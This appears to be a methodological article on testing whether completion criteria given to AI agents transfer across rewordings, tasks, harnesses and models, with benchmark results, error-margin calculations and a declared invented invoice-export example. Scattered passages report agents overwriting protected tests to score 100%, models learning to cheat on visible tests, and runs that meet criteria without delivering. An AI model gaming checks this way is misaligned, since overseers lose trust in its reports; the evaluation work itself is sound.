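One part of the study comes close to directly testing a definition of done. The first version of the brief didn't say that each step should happen only once. Zhang and colleagues added that rule and told the agent that when the user mentioned a finished step, it should confirm the step was done and not repeat it. On the same 32 projects, DeepSeek V4 Pro's successes then rose from 16 to 32 with reasoning (50 percentage points), but only from 4 to 11 without it (22 points).

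### When the user's requests change

In the wording test, a different model rewrote all the user's requests for steps. Some runs also included ambiguous requests that could refer to either of two available steps, and the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. Each figure below is the success rate over 64 runs of Qwen3-235B without reasoning, on projects with 15 steps.

| Arrangement | Original wording | Reworded requests | Reworded, with ambiguous requests added |
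|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% | 31% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% | 31% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% | 45% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% | 50% |

The gate did worse because its matcher failed to link some requests to the right step. It identified the right step all 1,216 times with the original wording but made 29 mistakes with the new wording, nearly all on variations of one phrase. It matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a different equipment step instead of "place the main equipment order". The program then reported that the step was done or had to wait, so the agent left it out. An agent with only the transcript interpreted the same phrase correctly.

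An error rate of 2.4% therefore lowered the gate's success rate by 22 points, because one missed step fails a whole run. The size of the drop is a poor guide to other rewordings, since another set might have avoided that phrase or included several like it. The success rate with the directive alone fell even further, probably because nothing stopped the agent from also doing work it shouldn't.

On the ambiguous requests, the matcher correctly chose no step, but the gate still allowed any step that was ready. The agent went ahead on 32 of these 111 requests when it should have asked. With the checklist, it went ahead on 45.

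Rewording barely changed the checklist's score, which went from 62% to 61%, but its advantage over the transcript fell from 21 points to 11 and disappeared once the ambiguous requests were added. With 64 runs per figure, the fall from 21 to 11 could easily be chance. Even so, a stable success rate isn't enough to show that the checklist stayed as useful.

A gate also works only where a program can determine from its records what the agent may do. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act, a gate that enforced the matcher's decisions lowered a smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. For the invoices, a gate could reliably prevent the agent from emailing the same customer twice, but it would be unreliable at determining whether a customer's message amounts to a cancellation.

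### Rewording the definition itself

Zhang and colleagues reworded the user's requests but not the rules in the brief. There is less evidence on rewording the rules. To remedy Fable 5.1's early stopping, Anthropic recommends instructions that open with a statement that the model is working autonomously and the user isn't watching. Anthropic says this opening "carries much of the effect" and advises developers to keep it as written. It gives no figures and doesn't say whether it tried other phrasings, so the effect could come from the exact words or from the information that nobody will answer.

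The instruction may also make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request. Anthropic suggests adding a sentence that lists any confirmations the user still wants. The manager could keep the opening and add that the agent must ask when the export and the sales report don't match.

A definition of done may not carry over to new wordings, because paraphrasing a prompt can change how agents behave. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that they remained brittle when prompts were rephrased, despite two years of rapid progress in capability. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded prompts that gave agents no particular goal. A Llama model produced work in 53% of runs with the original prompt, and in 80% to 100% with two rewordings that meant the same. Each rewording had only ten runs per setting, and wording may matter more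 when the prompt gives the agent no goal.

Some tests change more than the wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses "cousin prompts", which express similar intentions with small differences. In a pilot, it varied the number in instructions such as "at least" or "around" a certain number of words, and found that models were sensitive to the change, especially with "around". Because 200 words and 210 words are different requirements, this is useful evidence about reusing a criterion with a new threshold, not about rewording the same one. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of agents' robustness varied the system around the instruction, such as the tools or prompt template, and paid less attention to the instruction itself.

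A good result on a paraphrase test can also be misleading. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot controllers, points out that a controller that understands every paraphrase looks the same as one that ignores the instruction. To separate them, it gives the robot an instruction for the wrong task and calculates

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

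If a robot succeeds 90% of the time with the right instruction and 81% with the wrong one, the result is 0.1, so at most a tenth of its success depends on reading the instruction. Similarly, an agent that leaves out draft invoices under five phrasings of the rule may understand all five, or it may leave out drafts by default.

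## Testing whether a set of criteria transfers

To find out whether an agent leaves out draft invoices because of a rule or by default, a team can run it again without the rule. A transfer test makes the same comparison on a larger scale, first on the original tasks and then under changed conditions.

### The steps

1. Write the held-out checks before the agent starts, and keep them where it can't read or change them.
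2. Run the original tasks with the criteria and without them. Keep the model, harness and spending limit the same, and start every run from a clean copy of the files and data.
3. Change one thing and run both versions again. Use new tasks in one round, another harness or model in the next, and reworded criteria in a third.
4. Read a random sample of the passing runs by hand, and disable the code that should be doing the work to see whether any test fails.
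5. Revise the criteria, then test the revision on cases that played no part in it.

The held-out checks have to be fair to the runs without criteria. For example, the manager's definition for the invoice export fixes the column order. If a check requires that order and only the agents given the definition know it, the others will fail and the criteria will seem very effective. Arbitrary details like this should go in the request that both groups receive.

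Each new condition needs its own runs without the criteria. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran 87 tasks with and without the same skills, using three models in three harnesses. The skills raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 20 points in OpenCode (from 24% to 44%) and by 12 points in Codex (from 42% to 54%). Without the runs that left out the skills, they would have seemed to work better in Codex, where the final pass rate was higher. If only the wording of the criteria changes, the team can reuse its earlier runs without criteria, as long as the supplier hasn't updated the model since.

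An average gain can also hide harm on particular tasks. In Cheng's study, the skills raised the average in all nine combinations of model and harness, but on 32 of the 87 tasks they helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each version of a task had only three runs per combination. Others look real. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved an exam-scheduling task in all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them, because the skills favoured a method that the model had trouble carrying out.

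Changing one thing at a time takes some care, because moving from Claude Code to Codex usually changes both the model and the harness, and a worse result could come from either. *SkillBuffBench*, which has published its design but no results yet, will run a common pool of models in four harnesses and compare harnesses only within the same model. It will also test separately whether agents find the right skill in a library, because good instructions can't help an agent that never opens them. A simpler precaution is to verify what each agent received. Ma and colleagues computed digital fingerprints of the files in their data-table experiment and confirmed that the task file was identical in all 18 runs.

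### Testing the checks

A held-out check can be wrong too, and then every measure based on it is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for building agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. Seven had faulty tasks, which an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had checks that could misjudge the result, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

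Some of the faults were large. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, more than an agent running GPT-4o. The tasks it passed asked for things the airline's rules forbid, and the check tested only whether the database was unchanged. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, 13 of 46 problems had broken because the websites had changed.

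A team can catch many such faults by trying its checks on results it already knows to be right or wrong. For the export, a correct file made by hand should pass, while an untouched application and a file that includes drafts should both fail. Zhao and colleagues used known correct results this way in SpecBench, where every task has a reference solution that passes both the visible and the held-out tests.

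Pilot runs help reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks or solves only hard ones. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applied their checklist to agents doing machine-learning research. Its pilot exposed shortcuts that the final test blocked. In that test, a separate agent scored the results on data the working agent couldn't access.

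### Three measures

For each condition, the team counts how many runs met the criteria and how many delivered the intended result, as judged by the held-out checks and the reading by hand. Three measures follow from these counts:

- **Criterion-intent gap** = share of runs that met the criteria − share that delivered
- **False completion rate** = runs that met the criteria but didn't deliver / runs that met the criteria
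- **Effect of the criteria** = share that delivered with the criteria − share that delivered without them

The gap and the false completion rate show how far the team can trust the criteria as a sign of success. The effect shows whether giving the criteria to the agent improves its work. Criteria can do well on one count and badly on the other. For example, a very strict set might never pass a bad result but also never help the agent produce a better one.

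The false completion rate leaves out runs that the agent declared finished without meeting the criteria. The team should count those runs separately. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on tests, uses a similar denominator. It divides the number of cheating solutions by the number that pass the visible tests, since a solution that fails those tests hasn't exploited them. The false completion rate is broader because it also includes honest mistakes.

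### Invented results for the invoice export

Suppose a software team tries the manager's revised definition of done on 50 tasks, each adding an invoice export to a different application. The team runs every task once with the definition and once without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

With the criteria, 46 of the 50 runs meet them, and 32 of those 46 deliver a usable export. None of the other four runs delivers. Without the criteria, 20 of the 50 runs deliver. The three measures are:

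- gap = 46/50 − 32/50 = 92% − 64% = 28 points
- false completion rate = (46 − 32)/46 = 14/46 ≈ 30%
- effect = 32/50 − 20/50 = 64% − 40% = 24 points

The criteria seem to help, but nearly a third of the runs that meet them still fail. If three of the four rejected runs had actually delivered, the gap would shrink to 22 points, but the false completion rate would still be 30%. The team should therefore read some rejected runs as well as passing ones.

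With p₁ and p₀ as the two success rates and n runs in each group, the 95% margin of error for the effect is approximately

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

= 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) ≈ 0.19

The estimated effect is therefore 24 points, though the true value could plausibly be from 5 to 43. The team then repeats the comparison on 50 new tasks, such as exporting stock lists and staff rotas.

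| Tasks | Delivered with criteria | Delivered without criteria | Effect, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 of 50 (64%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 24 ± 19 points |
| New | 24 of 50 (48%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 10 ± 19 points |

The team can't conclude that the criteria fail to transfer, even though only the 24-point effect on the original tasks is clearly above zero. The two effects differ by 14 points, and the margin of error for that difference is √(19² + 19²) ≈ 27 points. The criteria might work just as well on the new tasks, or they might do nothing there. The team has learned only that an effect above about 29 points on the new tasks is unlikely.

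The formula is also rough for small samples. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that intervals of this kind are unreliable for tests with a few hundred items or fewer. The choice of formula makes little difference here, because Newcombe's method, which suits small samples better, gives an interval of 4 to 41 points for the original tasks instead of 5 to 43. The choice matters more when nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails.

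### How many tasks a test needs

Many people try a prompt three times and trust it if nothing goes wrong. If an agent fails with probability f, it succeeds three times in a row with probability (1 − f)³. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring this limit below 10%. Likewise, if the team reviews ten randomly chosen runs by hand that passed every check and finds nothing wrong, up to 26% of such runs could still be bad.

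Comparing two success rates takes far more runs. Suppose the agent really succeeds on 70% of tasks without the criteria and 80% with them. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent tasks it needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

With 50 tasks per group, an effect would have to be about 27 points for the team to have the same chance of detecting it. To distinguish a 24-point effect on the original tasks from a 10-point effect on the new ones, the team would need about 380 tasks in each of the four groups. Few teams can run that many, so most tests of transfer will detect only large effects. A small test is still useful for finding out how the agent fails, since a single export full of cancelled invoices is enough to reveal a missing condition.

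Running the same tasks both ways can make a test more sensitive if the team compares the results task by task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. *EconSkills* (2026), for example, tested agents that look up economic data on live websites. It ran 100 new variants of its tasks three times each with a matching skill and three times each without one. The success rate was 49.3% with the skill and 41.0% without it. In 46 of the 300 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded only with the skill, and in 21 it succeeded only without it.

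The 8.3-point gain has a margin of error of about 5 points when the two sets of runs are paired by task, compared with about 8 if they had used unrelated tasks. The 5-point margin assumes that the three runs of each variant are independent. If those runs nearly always agreed, the margin would be about 9 points and the gain could be due to chance.

### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

If the team had only one export task and ran it 50 times, it would learn how reliably the agent completes that task but very little about any other. For example, if the application stores dates in an odd format that confuses the agent, all 50 runs may fail for the same reason.

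Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much runs of the same task resemble each other. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. If each task has R runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, then treating all the runs as independent understates the variance of the success rate by a factor of

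1 + (R − 1)ρ

The median value of ρ was 0.744, so with five runs per problem the factor is about 4. At that correlation, ten export tasks with five runs each would give the team about as much information as 13 separate tasks with one run each. The margin of error on the team's 64% success rate would double, from 13 points to 27.

This matters only if the team wants to know about other tasks. If it cares only about those ten applications, repeated runs are the right thing to collect, and the usual formula understates the result's precision. A test of transfer is about new tasks, so Zhou and colleagues' advice suits it well. They recommend using two or three runs per task in a pilot to estimate ρ, then spending the rest of the budget on more tasks. In their study, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for the median model by only 14%. However, they studied single answers,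 with settings that keep a model's output fairly consistent. An agent's runs may vary more over a long task, which would make repeating them more useful.

Tasks can overlap even when no two are the same. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from a collection of school mathematics in which each template produces many variants. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The effect was much weaker for real software issues, where 40 issues from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The team's 50 applications would be a poor sample if one supplier had built them all on the same billing system.

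Statistical corrections can't fully make up for having too few sources in a test. One standard method resamples whole projects instead of individual issues. In Qiu's experiments, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the issues came from two projects, and never when they came from one. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the variation between projects from other systems' earlier results. A team that has already tested agents on several applications could use those results to estimate the variation between applications.

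Adding models or wordings doesn't create new tasks either. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had three LLMs review the same code changes. In its pilot data, pooling all the reviews gave an apparently significant result (p = 0.044). After accounting for the relation between reviews of the same change, p rose to 0.19, so the result could easily be chance. Running five wordings on 50 tasks gives 250 runs but still only 50 tasks. It also tests only five wordings, so the team can conclude that the criteria work with those five, but not that they work with rewording in general.

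*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The team could likewise run its tasks twice without the criteria. If the two sets of results differ by much more than the margin, the margin is probably too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do both the paired and the grouped calculations.

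### Revising without fooling yourself

After the agent has tried the 50 new tasks, the team will probably read the failures and revise the criteria. For example, if the agent compared the stock export with a report produced by the same faulty code, the team might add that the comparison needs an independent record. Those 50 tasks can't fairly test the revision because the team used them to write it, so the team needs to set aside some tasks at the start that nobody looks at until the revision is final.

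Early gains often shrink on new cases. Gao tested whether an agent's notes about a fault helped with the repair. On two tasks, the repair succeeded in all four runs with one section of the notes and in none of the four runs without notes. But Gao had chosen those tasks because notes had already seemed to help. With new notes on another project, all six attempts failed, and on a third project an early advantage reversed when Gao repeated the experiment.

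Testing more wordings increases the chance of a false positive. If a team compares five rewordings with the original at the 5% significance level, and none makes a real difference, the chance that at least one will appear to make a difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The wording with the best score will usually look better than it is, so the team should test it again on unused tasks before adopting it.

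Testing every combination of task, harness, model and wording would use up most budgets, so it makes more sense to test the next planned change. If the company plans to replace its model next month, the team should run its current tasks on the new model, with and without the criteria, and test the stock lists later.
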